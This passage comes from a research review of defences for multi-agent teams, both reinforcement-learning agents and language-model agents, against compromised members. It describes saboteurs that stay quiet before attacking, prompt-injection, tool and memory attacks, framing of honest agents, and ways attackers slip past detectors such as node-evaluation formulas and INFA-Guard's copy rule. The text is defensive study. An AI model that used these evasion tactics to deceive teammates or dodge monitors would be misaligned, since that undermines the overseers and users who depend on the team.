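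In a team of five, each agent receives messages from four others. If even one of them lies, only three of the six possible pairs of messages contain no lie, which is not a majority. AME's guarantee for quantities then requires the agent to act on one message at a time. Yu and colleagues found that AME performed poorly without attacks for this reason. Sun and colleagues had reported better results with larger teams.

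The comparison also put AME at a disadvantage when there were attacks. Yu and colleagues altered each message with a fixed probability instead of limiting the number of false ones. At a probability of 0.3, which they used in some tests, at least two of an agent's four messages would be false about 35% of the time, and AME's guarantee does not cover those cases.

Training against attackers also slightly reduced performance when there were none. ADMAC did not show this drop in every task, and in the search for prey it did better without attacks than a standard method with no defence. Some defences also need more computation or communication. *Towards High Semantic Fidelity* (2026) notes that existing schemes typically add communication stages, which make training and use more demanding. It proposes a different message format designed to survive transmission errors and remain readable, but this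 would not help if the sender were lying.

### Falling back on one's own observations

An agent that distrusts its teammates can ignore all their messages. In some of Sun and colleagues' tests, agents misled by attackers did worse than one that never communicated. In the treasure task, however, agents cannot see the treasures they can collect, so without messages they have to search at random.

An agent also needs a policy that works without messages. The non-communicating agent in Sun and colleagues' tests trained without them from the start, but an agent that has always received messages may do badly when they stop. ADMAC has this weakness if every weight drops to zero, because the agent then uses only the scores from its own observations. During policy training, it always added its teammates' scores to them.

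Suppose a team earns 10 points if it relies on an honest member and 2 if that member is malicious. A well-practised fallback policy earns 7 in either case, so the team should switch to it once it thinks the chance that the member is malicious is above 37.5%. If the fallback earns only 4 because the team has never practised it, the team should wait until that chance exceeds 75%. A team that hasn't practised its fallback therefore earns less after switching and also gives a saboteur more time before it switches.

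The agent also needs a rule for when to switch. With AME, it could change policy whenever the winning action has too few votes for the guarantee. Sun and colleagues suggest something similar, where an agent trains several policies for different subset sizes and chooses between them as it goes. Their advice on which size to choose is unclear, because they recommend smaller subsets for more robustness but in one passage suggest larger ones when the winning action has too few votes.

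*BARD-MARL* (Murimi, 2026) describes a way to disconnect suspected agents without new training. Each agent controls the traffic lights at one junction and receives messages from its neighbours. A detector gives every agent a suspicion score, and the system can cut the message links between flagged agents and their neighbours. The neighbours keep their own observations and their other links.

In a simulated grid of 100 junctions with 10% of the lights stuck on one setting, a faulty light had about a 98% chance of scoring higher on the detector than an honest one. But the tests gave the detector the true share of faulty lights, which an operator would not know, and Murimi left the choice of a threshold to future work. Murimi also reports detection separately from the effect of cutting links, because finding the right agent does not show that traffic will flow better without its messages.

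### Practising with links missing

In *Robust Multi-agent Communication Based on Decentralization-Oriented Adversarial Training*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) counted how often trained agents used each communication link. With one method, 30% of the links carried nearly 70% of the communication. Cutting off a member on one of these busy links may harm the team more than the member would have.

Ma and colleagues trained an adversary to find the important communication links. At each step, it could block any of them. Its reward rose when the team did badly and fell with each link it blocked, so it learned to block only the links that mattered most. The researchers then retrained the team's communication policy with the adversary active, which forced the agents to find other ways to share information.

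They applied this method, called DMAC, to two existing ways of communicating and tested both in four tasks. Against attackers that learned and adapted, DMAC improved robustness by 48% to 99% compared with two other defences. The retrained teams also did better than teams using the other defences when nobody attacked. So practising without important links need not make a team worse at its normal work, perhaps because the original agents had settled on a few links too early.

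### Teammates that act maliciously

A compromised traffic light can still hold up cars after its teammates block its messages, so a fallback policy may have to handle a teammate's actions as well as its messages. In *Learning Robust Multi-Agent Policies via Selective Adversarial Fault Induction*, Mguni, Sun and colleagues (2025) propose training a team with members that sometimes malfunction.

MARTA adds two more learners during training. The Switcher decides when a malfunction should occur and which agent it should affect. The Adversary then controls that agent, either at random or to do the most damage. The other agents learn to respond. The Switcher loses some reward for each malfunction, so it triggers them when they do the most harm. In a traffic game, it concentrated malfunctions at junctions and at the points where cars entered or left.

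The Switcher is penalized for each malfunction it causes, which keeps the team from becoming too cautious. Without the penalty, the Switcher could cause malfunctions all the time, and the agents would learn to act as if a teammate might fail at any moment. A higher penalty makes the team better at normal work but prepares it only for the most harmful failures.

Mguni and colleagues compared standard learning methods with and without MARTA while agents malfunctioned. Adding MARTA to one of these methods improved the final score by 11% in the traffic game and by 45% in a game where agents combined their strength to collect food. In a combat game, the improvement was 115% in the smaller of two scenarios but only 9% in the larger. The researchers note that one failure matters more in a small team, which has fewer members to compensate. Each result averages only three training runs.

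Comparing MARTA with EIR, an earlier method for teams with possibly hostile members, shows that it matters which failures a team trains on. The two methods did about equally well when the same agent malfunctioned in training and testing, but MARTA did better in all four games when any agent could malfunction at any time during testing.

A team trained with MARTA needs no detector or switching rule, because its normal policy already includes the response to a faulty member. The team therefore cannot exclude an honest member by mistake. But Mguni and colleagues designed MARTA mainly for faults such as stuck motors, which they distinguish from saboteurs that coordinate to mislead a team.

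### Saboteurs that wait

In *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks*, Sun and Wang (2026) analyse deliberate sabotage mathematically. A central planner assigns an action to every agent, but an unknown group of compromised agents may secretly do something else. The planner sees its own plan and the outcome but not what each agent did. It looks for the policy that gives the best result when the compromised agents do as much damage as they can.

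Making random choices can help a team with saboteurs in it, but only if the saboteurs can't see the team's plan before they act. Suppose a robot must leave through one of two doors and a compromised teammate can block one. If the teammate knows which door the robot will use, it can always block that door. If it has to choose before it knows, the robot can get out half the time by picking a door at random.

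The planner may also learn nothing about the danger if the saboteurs don't attack. Suppose the best policy guarantees 8 points per round, but the team uses another that earns 8 while the saboteurs cooperate and would earn only 2 if they attacked. After 100 rounds, the team's score matches the best guarantee, even though it risked losing 6 points in every round. Sun and Wang proved that no learning method can always detect this gap from plans and outcomes alone, because a safe policy and an unsafe one can produce identical records.

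They also designed a learner that never tries to identify the saboteurs. Its total shortfall from the best guaranteed score grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. The proof assumes that the learner can solve a difficult optimisation problem. The learner also does not close the hidden gap, so the team could still lose heavily if quiet saboteurs began to attack.

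Closer monitoring might not reveal the gap, because a saboteur that has not yet acted has done nothing suspicious. A team with a good simulator could instead use it to make each member fail, as MARTA does, and measure how much the team would lose.

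## Language-model teams that weight answers by credibility

ADMAC checks each message against what the receiver already knows. When the receiver knows too little for that, a team can judge the sender by its record instead. *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring* (Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh, 2025) presents such a system for language-model agents that all answer the same question. Agents with a good record have more influence on the team's answer, and the system never expels an agent.

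### How an agent gains and loses credibility

Every agent starts with a credibility score of 0.5. The system handles each question as follows:

1. Each agent drafts an answer. Agents with a link between them can read each other's answers and revise their own.
2. The system combines the answers, using the scores as weights. It can turn each text into a list of numbers, take a weighted average and pick the answer closest to it. It can also give the answers and scores to a trusted model, the coordinator, which writes the final answer.
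3. The team receives a reward between −1 for a misleading answer and 1 for a good one.
4. The system estimates how much each agent contributed to the result.
5. It multiplies each agent's score by 1 + η × contribution × reward, where η sets how fast scores change.

If the agents don't communicate, the system can measure their contributions with Shapley values, which come from game theory. An agent's Shapley value is a weighted average of how much the reward changes when its answer is added to each possible group of the other answers. If the agents do communicate, removing one would change what the others say, so a separate model reads the conversation and estimates the contributions.

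Suppose A and B are honest, M is malicious, the team decides by weighted vote, and η is 1. On every question, A gives the right answer while M persuades B to support a wrong one.

| Round | Weight behind right answer (A) | Weight behind wrong answer (B and M) | Contributions of A, B and M | New scores of A, B and M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 | 0.45, 0.35, 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 | 0.41, 0.25, 0.08 |
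| 3 | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.73, 0.27, 0.09 |

In round 3, A outvotes the other two. B is honest but has lost nearly half its score because it believed M. M's score rises slightly in the last round because the team succeeded and M received a small share of the credit.

Scores would normally change more slowly. The score changes Ebrahimi and colleagues report from real runs suggest η was about 0.1. At that rate, this team would get 21 questions wrong before A could outvote B and M.

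The reported changes also fit a slightly different rule, which compares each agent's contribution with an equal share. After a team of five gave a wrong answer, an agent with no contribution gained 2%, and one with a 40% contribution lost 2%, even though it had started with the right answer. Another agent had given the team's wrong answer from start to finish, and its score did not change. So the estimates of who caused a mistake can be questionable.

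### Tests with a malicious majority

Ebrahimi and colleagues mainly tested teams of five agents, three of which had instructions to introduce subtle errors. Each team ran on one of three small models. The tasks included school mathematics, competition mathematics, multiple-choice questions on mathematics and statistics, and open research questions. The agents worked alone, in a chain ordered by credibility, or with six random links that changed for each question.

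The table gives accuracy with random links. The comparison system used the same coordinator but did not give it the scores.

| Model | School mathematics, without scores | School mathematics, with scores | Multiple choice, without scores | Multiple choice, with scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 39.5% | 47.5% | 20.5% | 35.5% |
| Mistral (7B) | 6% | 12% | 12% | 21% |
| Qwen2.5 (7B) | 65% | 75.5% | 17.5% | 43% |

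The scores helped every model here, but Mistral's multiple-choice accuracy was still below the 25% that random guessing would give. The gains were smaller, about 2 to 6 percentage points, when Llama agents worked alone. In the chain, the scores raised accuracy in most tests but lowered Mistral's by 7 points on research questions.

With one to four malicious agents out of five, accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed at about 31%, which is not much better than guessing. The simpler methods never exceeded 24%.

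Plain majority voting beat credibility scoring on school mathematics, even though most of the agents were malicious. Some malicious agents eventually gave the right answer, either because honest agents persuaded them or to hide their intentions. The researchers acknowledge that real attackers may be harder to influence.

### Where the reward comes from

Credibility scoring can overcome a malicious majority because it relies on a judge outside the team. In the experiments, GPT-4o mini rated the team's answers and estimated the agents' contributions. The reward could also come from a person or a known correct answer. Without an outside source, the system could not tell an honest minority from a malicious one.

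A poor judge makes the credibility scores unreliable. When Llama 3.2 replaced GPT-4o mini as judge, the Qwen team's accuracy on school mathematics fell by 54%. Llama sometimes returned only two contribution scores for five agents. On programming tasks, GPT-4o mini also often approved code that did not work, even though it had a reference solution and tests. On 50 programming tasks, a single agent solved 32% before communicating with the others, while teams using credibility scores solved 12% or 16%.

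A stronger judge would make fewer mistakes, but Ebrahimi and colleagues note that it might then be simpler to have the judge do the task. The method therefore makes most sense where checking an answer is much easier than finding it.

### When a wrong result looks reasonable

Zhang and colleagues argue that reputation based on results does not suit debates between language models. An online buyer can see what a seller delivered, but a debate produces one joint answer without showing which agents were responsible for it. Agents can also invent a consensus or pressure others to conform, which may produce a wrong answer that looks reasonable. A system that rewards reasonable-looking results would then reward the agents that misled the team.

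Their system, MiniRep, therefore examines each answer before using it:

1. It estimates the answer's quality from how well it agrees with the others and from the verdict of a small language model trained to recognise correct answers. Agents that run on the same underlying model count as one source of agreement.
2. A detector looks for signs of manipulation, such as a false claim that everyone agrees. MiniRep blocks an answer for the current task if the combined evidence is strong enough.
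3. It multiplies the agent's historical weight by *e*^(3*d* − 8*r*), where *d* is the answer's quality minus the median quality and *r* is its risk.
4. It limits the combined weight of agents that run on the same model. Three such agents with equal weights count as only 1.11 agents.
5. It selects seven of the ten agents, combines their answers by weight and then updates every agent's record.

Suppose three malicious agents have a historical weight of 5 each, while seven honest ones have 2 each. If the three agree on a wrong answer, a simple weighted vote accepts it by 15 to 14. If MiniRep rates the wrong answer's quality 0.4 below the median and its risk at 0.1, the multiplier is *e*^(−2), or about 0.14, so the three agents' combined weight falls from 15 to about 2 before the limit in step 4 is applied. If MiniRep had blocked their answers, each agent would have kept about two millionths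 of its weight, which amounts to exclusion for one task.

MiniRep does not need the correct answer while the team is working, but training its small model required correct answers. Its measure of agreement would also become less reliable if most agents colluded, and only three of the ten agents in the tests were malicious.

### Testing MiniRep

Zhang and colleagues compared MiniRep with seven other methods, including equal voting and the beta reputation rule described earlier. They used 100 tasks of each type and tested 112 combinations of team, attack and choice of malicious agents. The table shows MiniRep's average accuracy and that of the best alternative in each column.

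| Task | No attack, best alternative | No attack, MiniRep | Attack, best alternative | Attack, MiniRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 59.3% | 66.8% | 54.4% | 62.0% |
| Programming | 79.5% | 77.8% | 77.9% | 78.2% |
| Labelling emotions in text | 21.5% | 21.8% | 19.6% | 21.2% |

MiniRep was clearly ahead only in mathematics, mostly because it chose better answers in general. Attacks reduced its accuracy there by 4.8 points, compared with 0.9 points for beta reputation, whose accuracy was much lower to begin with.

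In other tests, malicious agents behaved well for 30 tasks before they attacked. On programming tasks with a team of mixed ability, MiniRep was the best method in five of eight such tests, tied for best in two and did worse than another method in one. In one test where agents running on strong models turned malicious, accuracy was 45% with equal voting, 75% with beta reputation and 81% with MiniRep.

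The main comparison had no rounds of debate. Every method combined the same stored answers, so the tests did not cover pressure to conform, which was part of the argument for MiniRep. The tests also assumed that agents kept the same identities and that the model behind each one was known. No attacker specifically targeted the models that check the answers.

### Tracing who agreed with whom

*Monitoring LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems Against Corruptions via Node Evaluation* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses contribution scores to decide which agents' messages to cut off. Agents comment on each other's answers, and a separate language model marks each exchange as agreement (1), neutral (0) or disagreement (−1).

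The system then works backwards from the last round, where an agent scores 1 if its answer matches the team's and −1 otherwise. To score an agent in an earlier round, the system takes each agent that received a message from it, multiplies the mark for that exchange by the receiver's score in the next round, and averages the products. The system flags an agent if its average score over all rounds differs from the other agents' by at least 1.5 on average.

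In a team of five GPT-4o agents, one attacker reduced accuracy on multiple-choice questions from 89% to 76%, and the defence raised it back to 86%. The defence identified the attacker 91% of the time. When it flagged the wrong agent, it usually chose one that the attacker had badly misled, so cutting off that agent's messages could still help the team.

The separate model is reliable under normal conditions. On 50 exchanges, its marks matched those of human raters 98% of the time with GPT-4o and 96% with DeepSeek-V3. This agreement doesn't show that the method would work with a corrupted rater or against an attacker that knows the formula. The table applies the formula to a team of five that answers, comments and then answers again.

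| Situation | Difference from the others' scores | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|
| One attacker insists on a wrong answer and nobody believes it | 2.0 | yes |
| The same, but a corrupted rater marks all exchanges with the attacker as agreement | 0.54 | no |
| The attacker gives a wrong answer, then agrees with everyone once they reject it | 0.67 | no |
| Two attackers support each other | 1.5 each | only just |
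| One honest agent has the right answer and the other four share a wrong one | 2.0 | yes, wrongly |

An attacker that backs down in time can therefore try to mislead the team on every question without losing its place on the team. With two attackers, one neutral mark on a comment about an attacker's first answer would reduce that attacker's difference to 1.46, below the threshold. The formula treats a lone expert the same as a lone saboteur, so the last row is the most worrying for honest agents.

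### Choosing between discounting and exclusion

Discounting has an advantage over exclusion when detection is poor. On mathematics tasks, MiniRep's detector flagged only about 35% of malicious answers, along with about 9% of non-malicious ones. A team that excluded only flagged agents would have missed most attacks. MiniRep could still reduce the weight of answers that looked poor but not suspicious enough to block.

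Zhang and colleagues tested two methods against the same attackers. Beta reputation kept more of them out of the selected group, while MiniRep gave those it let in less influence. With beta reputation, the group included a malicious answer in 31% of the mathematics tasks under attack, and the team adopted one in 41% of those cases. With MiniRep, the figures were 51% and 26%. With either method, the team adopted a malicious answer in roughly 13% of the tasks.

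Discounting also preserves useful work from a wrongly suspected agent, which exclusion would discard. Suppose the team faces a yes-or-no question, honest agents are right 80% of the time, malicious ones are right 20% of the time, and their errors are independent. If a suspect has a 70% chance of being honest, its answer has a 62% chance of being right. By probability theory, that answer should get about 35% of the weight of a trusted agent's, or ln(0.62/0.38) divided by ln(0.8/0.2). If the chance that the suspect is honest falls to 50%, its answer is no better than a coin toss, and the team loses nothing by ignoring it.

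But a saboteur that stays in the team can rebuild its score. Suppose η is 0.1 and the saboteur contributes half of every result. Under Ebrahimi and colleagues' rule, it loses 5% of its score when it makes the team fail and gains 5% when it helps the team succeed. If it alternates between the two, it still has 78% of its original score after sabotaging 100 of 200 questions. MiniRep makes this harder because its record of an agent's recent quality falls much faster than it recovers.

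A low weight also does not stop a saboteur from persuading others. In the earlier example, M did much of its damage by persuading B, whose vote counted more than M's. To prevent this, the team has to discount M's messages during the discussion as well as its final vote, or cut them off, as Wu and colleagues do.

Discounting is therefore suitable when the evidence against an agent is weak, its answers are often useful, and the team can tolerate a few mistakes while the scores adjust. Exclusion is better when the evidence is strong or the agent can do serious harm before its score falls.

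### Actions that cannot be averaged

In the warehouse example, agent E had a quarter of the normal weight, so its report of 90 raised the estimate by only about three units. Giving an agent less weight reduces the harm from a false number it reports. But if E can delete the stock database, a lower weight doesn't limit the damage, because the weight applies only to E's reports and not to its actions.

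Weights can still help a team choose between complete pieces of work. In MiniRep's programming tests, the team had to select one program because it could not average several. When the selected group included malicious programs, the team chose one of them 48% of the time with equal voting and 0.05% with MiniRep. The team could compare the programs before using any of them.

Weights are of little use when one agent can take an irreversible action alone. The agent's score falls only after it acts, and a lower score does not deter an attacker that needs to succeed only once. A weighted vote beforehand would help only if the agent could not act without it, and a wrong decision would still be final. For such actions, a team can withdraw a suspect's permission or require independent approval, while still counting its answers at a lower weight elsewhere.

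## Language-model networks that cut off, replace or repair an agent

Several defences limit a suspect's power to persuade its teammates by controlling which agents can read each other's messages. They treat the team as a graph, in which each point is an agent and each arrow carries one agent's replies to another. In every round, each agent reads the question and the replies that reach it, then writes a new reply. After a few rounds, the team usually takes the majority answer.

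### Removing a suspect's links

Miao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *BlindGuard*, respond to suspicion by removing links, which they call pruning. If *E* is the set of links and *F* is the set of flagged agents, the links that remain are

*E*⁺ = { (*i* → *j*) in *E* : *i* is not in *F* }.

If agents 1 and 2 both send replies to agent 3 and the system flags agent 2, agent 3 writes its next reply using only the question and agent 1's reply.

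The paper describes the pruning as working in both directions, but the formula removes only the links that carry a flagged agent's replies to others, so the agent can still read its teammates' messages. This helps a wrongly flagged honest agent keep up with the work, but it also lets a spy keep collecting information. The published procedure also combines all the agents' replies at the end, so a flagged agent keeps its vote unless the designer removes it.

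BlindGuard flags the agents whose replies, in the context of the whole team, differ most from the rest. It learns from normal conversations, without examples of attacks. Miao and colleagues tested it on teams running GPT-4o-mini, each with three attackers. After three rounds, they measured the attack success rate, which in this line of research is the share of agents that give malicious or incorrect answers. When attackers argued for wrong answers to common-sense questions, pruning the flagged agents lowered the rate from 50% to 22% in star-shaped networks and from 42% to 30% in random ones. When attackers had poisoned agents' memories, the rate in random networks fell from 25% to 7%.

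These results depend partly on the system always flagging three agents, the true number of attackers. In a team with one attacker, the same setting would cut off at least two honest agents. Miao and colleagues also tried flagging every agent whose score passed a threshold. Against one memory attack, this worked about as well in chains and trees, but the attack success rate rose from 9% to 15% in random networks and from 9% to 16% in stars.

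### What the team loses

The effect of cutting off an agent depends on the shape of the network. If eight agents can all read one another and one is cut off, each of the others loses one of its seven sources. In a chain of eight, where each agent sends its reply only to the next, cutting off the third also stops the work of the first two from reaching the last five. In a star, the outer agents communicate only through the one in the middle, so without it each of them works alone.

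The team loses more if the suspect has a skill or source that no other agent has, as when only agent E in the warehouse can read the delivery log. The BlindGuard tests barely measure this loss, because the agents mostly answered the same question and any of them could answer it.

Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Go Rogue*, argue that removing a critical agent makes a complex task collapse. Their method, AcMAS, keeps the agent and changes the numbers inside its language model. It first records the average pattern of these numbers during normal work. When an agent's pattern departs too far from the average, AcMAS moves it part of the way back:

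new pattern = current pattern + λ × (normal pattern − current pattern).

With λ at 0.5, a value of 10 whose normal level is 4 becomes 7. The researchers report that teams completed 97% of tasks with this correction and 83% with defences that isolate suspects. But the correction requires access to a model's internal numbers, which companies that sell models as an online service do not usually give customers.

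### Honest agents that repeat a lie

Cutting off an attacker does not help an agent that has already accepted the attacker's answer. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026) call such agents "infected" in *INFA-GUARD*. An infected agent is not under the attacker's control and answers correctly at first, but later switches to the answer the attacker is promoting and passes it to its neighbours just as it would a correct one.

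Zhou and colleagues let attackers act for one round, then compared a defence that dealt only with the attackers with one that also dealt with misled agents. After three rounds, the attack success rate was higher under the attackers-only defence, by 11% for a memory attack and 30% for a tool attack, in which the harmful instructions arrive through a tool that the agent uses, such as a web search.

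Misled agents also help to locate attackers. If honest agents go wrong only because of what they read, every misled agent must have a neighbour that is an attacker or has itself been misled. INFA-Guard estimates how likely each agent is to be an attacker and how likely it is to have been misled. If an agent looks misled but no neighbour looks suspicious, the system either clears the agent or flags its most suspicious neighbour.

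This reasoning can implicate an innocent neighbour, because a language model can give a right answer in one round and abandon it in the next on its own. INFA-Guard limits the risk by clearing an agent that is far from any known attacker and shows no rising trend, but this does not protect an honest agent that happens to be near one.

Once it has sorted the agents, INFA-Guard responds as follows:

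1. It picks the unflagged agent that is least likely to be an attacker.
2. It replaces each suspected attacker with a copy of that agent, including its model, role, memory and tools. The copy takes over the attacker's place in the network, so no links disappear.
3. It gives each misled agent's reply to a separate model, GPT-4o, which removes harmful or misleading content. The agent itself stays.
4. The team continues to the next round with the corrected replies.

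### Comparing the responses

Zhou and colleagues compared INFA-Guard with six other defences, which represent most of the responses a team might choose:

- G-Safeguard prunes the links of flagged agents, as BlindGuard does, but learns from labelled examples of attacks.
- AgentXposed questions agents to uncover hidden intentions. Its "Kick" version expels a suspect, and its "Guide" version tries to steer the suspect back to the task.
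- Challenger has agents question each other's answers.
- Inspector adds a reviewer that corrects messages before they arrive.
- AgentSafe controls which agents may see which messages and memories.

The table shows the attack success rate after three rounds in random networks of GPT-4o-mini agents. The first three columns cover prompt injection attacks, in which attackers are told to argue for wrong answers.

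| Response | Common sense | General knowledge | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Tool attack | Memory attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 59.3% | 41.0% | 18.0% | 67.5% | 38.3% |
| Pruning (G-Safeguard) | 31.7% | 17.5% | 6.7% | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| Expelling (AgentXposed-Kick) | 49.0% | 40.7% | 35.7% | 50.3% | 25.3% |
| Redirecting (AgentXposed-Guide) | 55.3% | 42.0% | 26.7% | 49.0% | 27.0% |
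| Challenging (Challenger) | 45.9% | 44.2% | 14.2% | 27.7% | 28.0% |
| Reviewing (Inspector) | 26.9% | 19.2% | 12.4% | 24.3% | 25.5% |
| Restricting access (AgentSafe) | 55.6% | 35.4% | 31.3% | 12.0% | 24.3% |
| Replacing and repairing (INFA-Guard) | 23.3% | 15.0% | 6.7% | 2.1% | 6.1% |

Replacing and repairing had the lowest rate in every column, although pruning matched it in mathematics. Its advantage over pruning was largest in the tool and memory attacks.

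Some of that advantage may come from GPT-4o, a stronger model than the agents it was helping. When repairing a reply, GPT-4o is instructed to give the correct answer as well as remove harmful content, whereas G-Safeguard prunes links without using a language model. But Inspector's reviewer also ran on GPT-4o and did worse than INFA-Guard in every column, so the stronger model cannot explain the whole advantage.

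*PropGuard* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a later study by other researchers, found a smaller advantage for INFA-Guard when it ran the same kinds of attack on random networks of GPT-4o-mini agents. Under tool attacks, the rate was 17.7% with INFA-Guard and 25.3% with G-Safeguard. On common-sense questions, G-Safeguard's pruning did slightly better, at 27.3% compared with 28.7%. Each group also found its own new method best overall, which is a reason to treat the exact rankings with caution.

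### When expelling suspects made things worse

On school mathematics, the expulsion defence left 35.7% of agents with wrong answers, about twice the 18.0% with no defence. Zhou and colleagues do not explain this result.

One possible cause is that the defence expelled the wrong agents. If a team has five honest members and three attackers, expelling one honest member raises the attackers' share from 38% to 43%. The honest agents also hear one fewer correct argument in each later round.

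Wrongful exclusion probably isn't the whole cause, because the version that expels nobody, at 26.7%, also did worse than no defence. Both versions question the agents, and the models that question them generated about twice as much text as the team. This questioning may distract a small model or make it doubt a correct calculation. The harm appeared after one round, when the rate was 10.7% with expulsion and 6.7% without a defence, and the gap widened in each of the next two rounds.

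The result could also be partly due to chance. The reported percentages suggest that each test had about 60 questions, and the majority answer was right on 65.0% of them with expulsion and 81.7% without, a difference of about ten questions. But Yan and colleagues found a similar pattern on another set of mathematics problems, where the expulsion defence did worse than no defence in chains, trees, stars and random networks. So did Challenger and Inspector, which don't expel anyone. This supports the idea that extra questioning and correction can disrupt mathematical work.

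Stronger agents may be less easily disturbed. When Zhou and colleagues repeated the school mathematics test with a much larger model, Qwen3-235B, the rate was 10.7% with expulsion and 11.0% without a defence, so expulsion no longer did harm but barely helped.

### Copies that share the same errors

Replacing a suspect with a copy of a trusted agent keeps the network intact, but the copy is likely to make the same mistakes as the original. Suppose a team has three honest agents and two attackers, and each honest agent is right 80% of the time, independently of the others. The table shows how often the majority is right after each response, assuming a copy always gives the same answer as its original.

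| Response to the two attackers | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| Expel them | 90% |
| Replace them with copies of one honest agent | 80% |
| Replace them with two agents that make independent errors | 94% |

When copies replace the attackers, three of the five votes always agree, so one agent in effect decides for the whole team. Expelling the attackers without replacing them would be better. Real copies may give different answers once they have read different messages, but in the round when INFA-Guard replaces an attacker, it also substitutes the copy's reply for the attacker's. A team could reduce the problem by counting copies as a single source, much as MiniRep limits the combined credibility weight of agents that run on the same model.

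The tests could hardly reveal this weakness, because all the agents in a team ran on the same model and probably shared many errors before the system copied any of them. Copying would remove some of the variety in a team that mixes models to avoid shared mistakes.

A copy of another agent also lacks the suspect's skills if the suspect was a specialist. If INFA-Guard replaced agent E with a copy of agent A, the warehouse team would have two agents that read A's record and still none that could read the delivery log.

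The worst case for INFA-Guard is mistaking an attacker for the team's most trustworthy member. If it detected two of three attackers and replaced both with copies of the third, the team would again have three attackers. An attacker that knew the rule could try to cause this by seeming as normal as possible until the system had chosen an agent to copy.

### Repairing the source and replaying later steps

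PropGuard, the method of Yan and colleagues, keeps every agent and tries to undo the harm. Its graph has a separate point for each agent in each round, because an agent may be sound in round 1 and misled in round 2. Arrows connect each agent's state to its own next state and to the states of the agents that used its message. The system works backwards and then forwards through this record:

1. A fast scoring model rates every state by its reply alone and selects the three most suspicious.
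2. A small language model, the inspector, starts from each of these and explores connected states. It can see the messages, memories and tool results behind each reply, and it decides when to stop.
3. Another model judges which of these states are harmful and whether the trouble came from a message, a tool, a memory or the agent itself.
4. The system treats a harmful state as a source if no earlier harmful state leads to it.
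5. It repairs each source, for example by cleaning a memory, running a tool again or having the agent write a new reply.
6. It then reruns every later step that depended on a source, in the original order.

Suppose a poisoned memory makes agent 1 give a wrong answer in the first round, agent 2 adopts that answer in the second, and agent 3 adopts it from agent 2 in the third. Pruning agent 1's links at that point would leave agents 2 and 3 misled. PropGuard would clean agent 1's memory, have it answer again, and then let agents 2 and 3 redo their work with the corrected messages.

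Yan and colleagues tested the value of repair by keeping the tracing but replacing repair and replay with pruning. The table shows how often the majority of agents in random networks gave the right answer or resisted the attack.

| | Common sense, prompt injection | Tool attack | Memory attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 55.0% | 51.7% | 53.3% |
| Trace the source, then prune | 76.7% | 86.7% | 85.0% |
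| Trace the source, then repair and replay | 83.3% | 96.7% | 93.3% |

Repair did better in all three settings, though by only four to six cases in each if these tests also had about 60 cases. Most of the improvement over no defence came from finding the right place to intervene.

Repair can also make a mistaken suspicion less harmful. In one memory attack the researchers describe, the fast scoring model selected three honest agents, because misled agents looked more suspicious than the attackers who had misled them. The inspector traced the messages back to all the real attackers but also named one honest agent as a source. PropGuard had that agent write its reply again instead of expelling it, and the team reached the correct answer without losing an honest member.

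Replaying takes time, particularly when the trouble starts early. If eight agents who can all read one another work for three rounds and the trouble starts with one reply in the first, the team has to redo that reply and all 16 from the next two rounds. In the researchers' tests, simpler graph-based defences ran faster than PropGuard. Replay also works only for steps the team can undo. It can correct a calculation, but it can't recover a payment that an agent has already sent.

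### Memory, tools and credentials

A suspect whose message links have been removed can still influence teammates through a shared notebook or use a tool directly. AgentSafe's results suggest that restricting access helps against some attacks more than others. In the comparison above, it reduced the success of tool attacks from 67.5% to 12.0%, but it made little difference on common-sense questions because agents could still mislead each other with arguments they were allowed to exchange. It was also unreliable against poisoned memories, where the attack success rate fell from 38.3% to 24.3% with GPT-4o-mini agents but rose from 44.0% to 47.7% with the larger Qwen model.

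Ending a suspect's access also leaves its earlier entries in place. Suppose agent E writes in the warehouse notebook that there are 90 parts, agent A copies the figure into a summary, and agent B uses the summary to plan the next order. The team then cuts E off. The figure is still in the notebook, the summary and the order plan, and only the notebook shows that it came from E. If the figure is wrong, deleting E's entry would correct only the notebook.

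To find the others, the team needs a record of where each piece of information came from. Jing and colleagues recommend keeping inputs from users, tools, teammates and outside sources distinguishable, and want researchers to test whether origin labels survive when an agent summarises a text. The warehouse team could use such labels to set aside everything that depends on E's entry until another agent has checked it. If the entries aren't labelled, the team may have to restore an older copy of the notebook. If it has made 60 entries since that copy, three of them by E, it would lose 57 entries by other members.

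Dividing the memory in advance limits how far a bad entry can spread. If E can write only to its own section and another agent checks each figure before copying it into the common section, the team can freeze E's section without losing anything else. But the check also delays every honest agent. Jing and colleagues consider memory partitioning and separate privileges likely to last longer as defences than general prompt filtering, but they note that recovery of a corrupted memory has been studied less systematically than attacks through user input.

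Cancelling an agent's credentials, such as passwords and access keys, is a separate step that BlindGuard, INFA-Guard and PropGuard do not include. If all five warehouse agents log in to the stock database with one password, the team can't shut E out without changing the password for everyone, and no one can tell from the database's log which changes E made. If each agent has its own key with only the permissions it needs, the team can cancel E's key without changing the others. The team should cancel the key before cleaning the notebook or the database, because an attacker that can still write to them can put the false entries back.

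## Framing honest agents in language-model teams

If the warehouse team cancels agent E's key because of false evidence, it loses an honest member and leaves the attacker in place. In radio networks, an attacker could ruin a node's reputation by sending false reports about it. Language-model agents can also argue against a teammate, spread rumours about it or persuade it to do the harm itself. Researchers have tested all of these attacks, but none of the experiments below measured how often framing leads a team to expel an honest agent.

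### Casting doubt on one agent

*GroupGuard* (Tao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack called "targeted suppression", in which several malicious agents keep casting doubt on one honest agent, whether or not it is right, so that the team stops listening to it. The paper distinguishes this from "false consensus", in which attackers endorse one another to push a wrong answer, and "group exclusion", in which they reject every outsider's proposals.

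The researchers simulated teams of five agents, two of them malicious, that talked for up to three rounds. Each agent had a role, such as expert, evaluator or decision-maker. The attackers were told to promote a wrong answer, challenge the target in every round with professional-sounding reasons, and support everyone else. They could read the public conversation but not alter any records.

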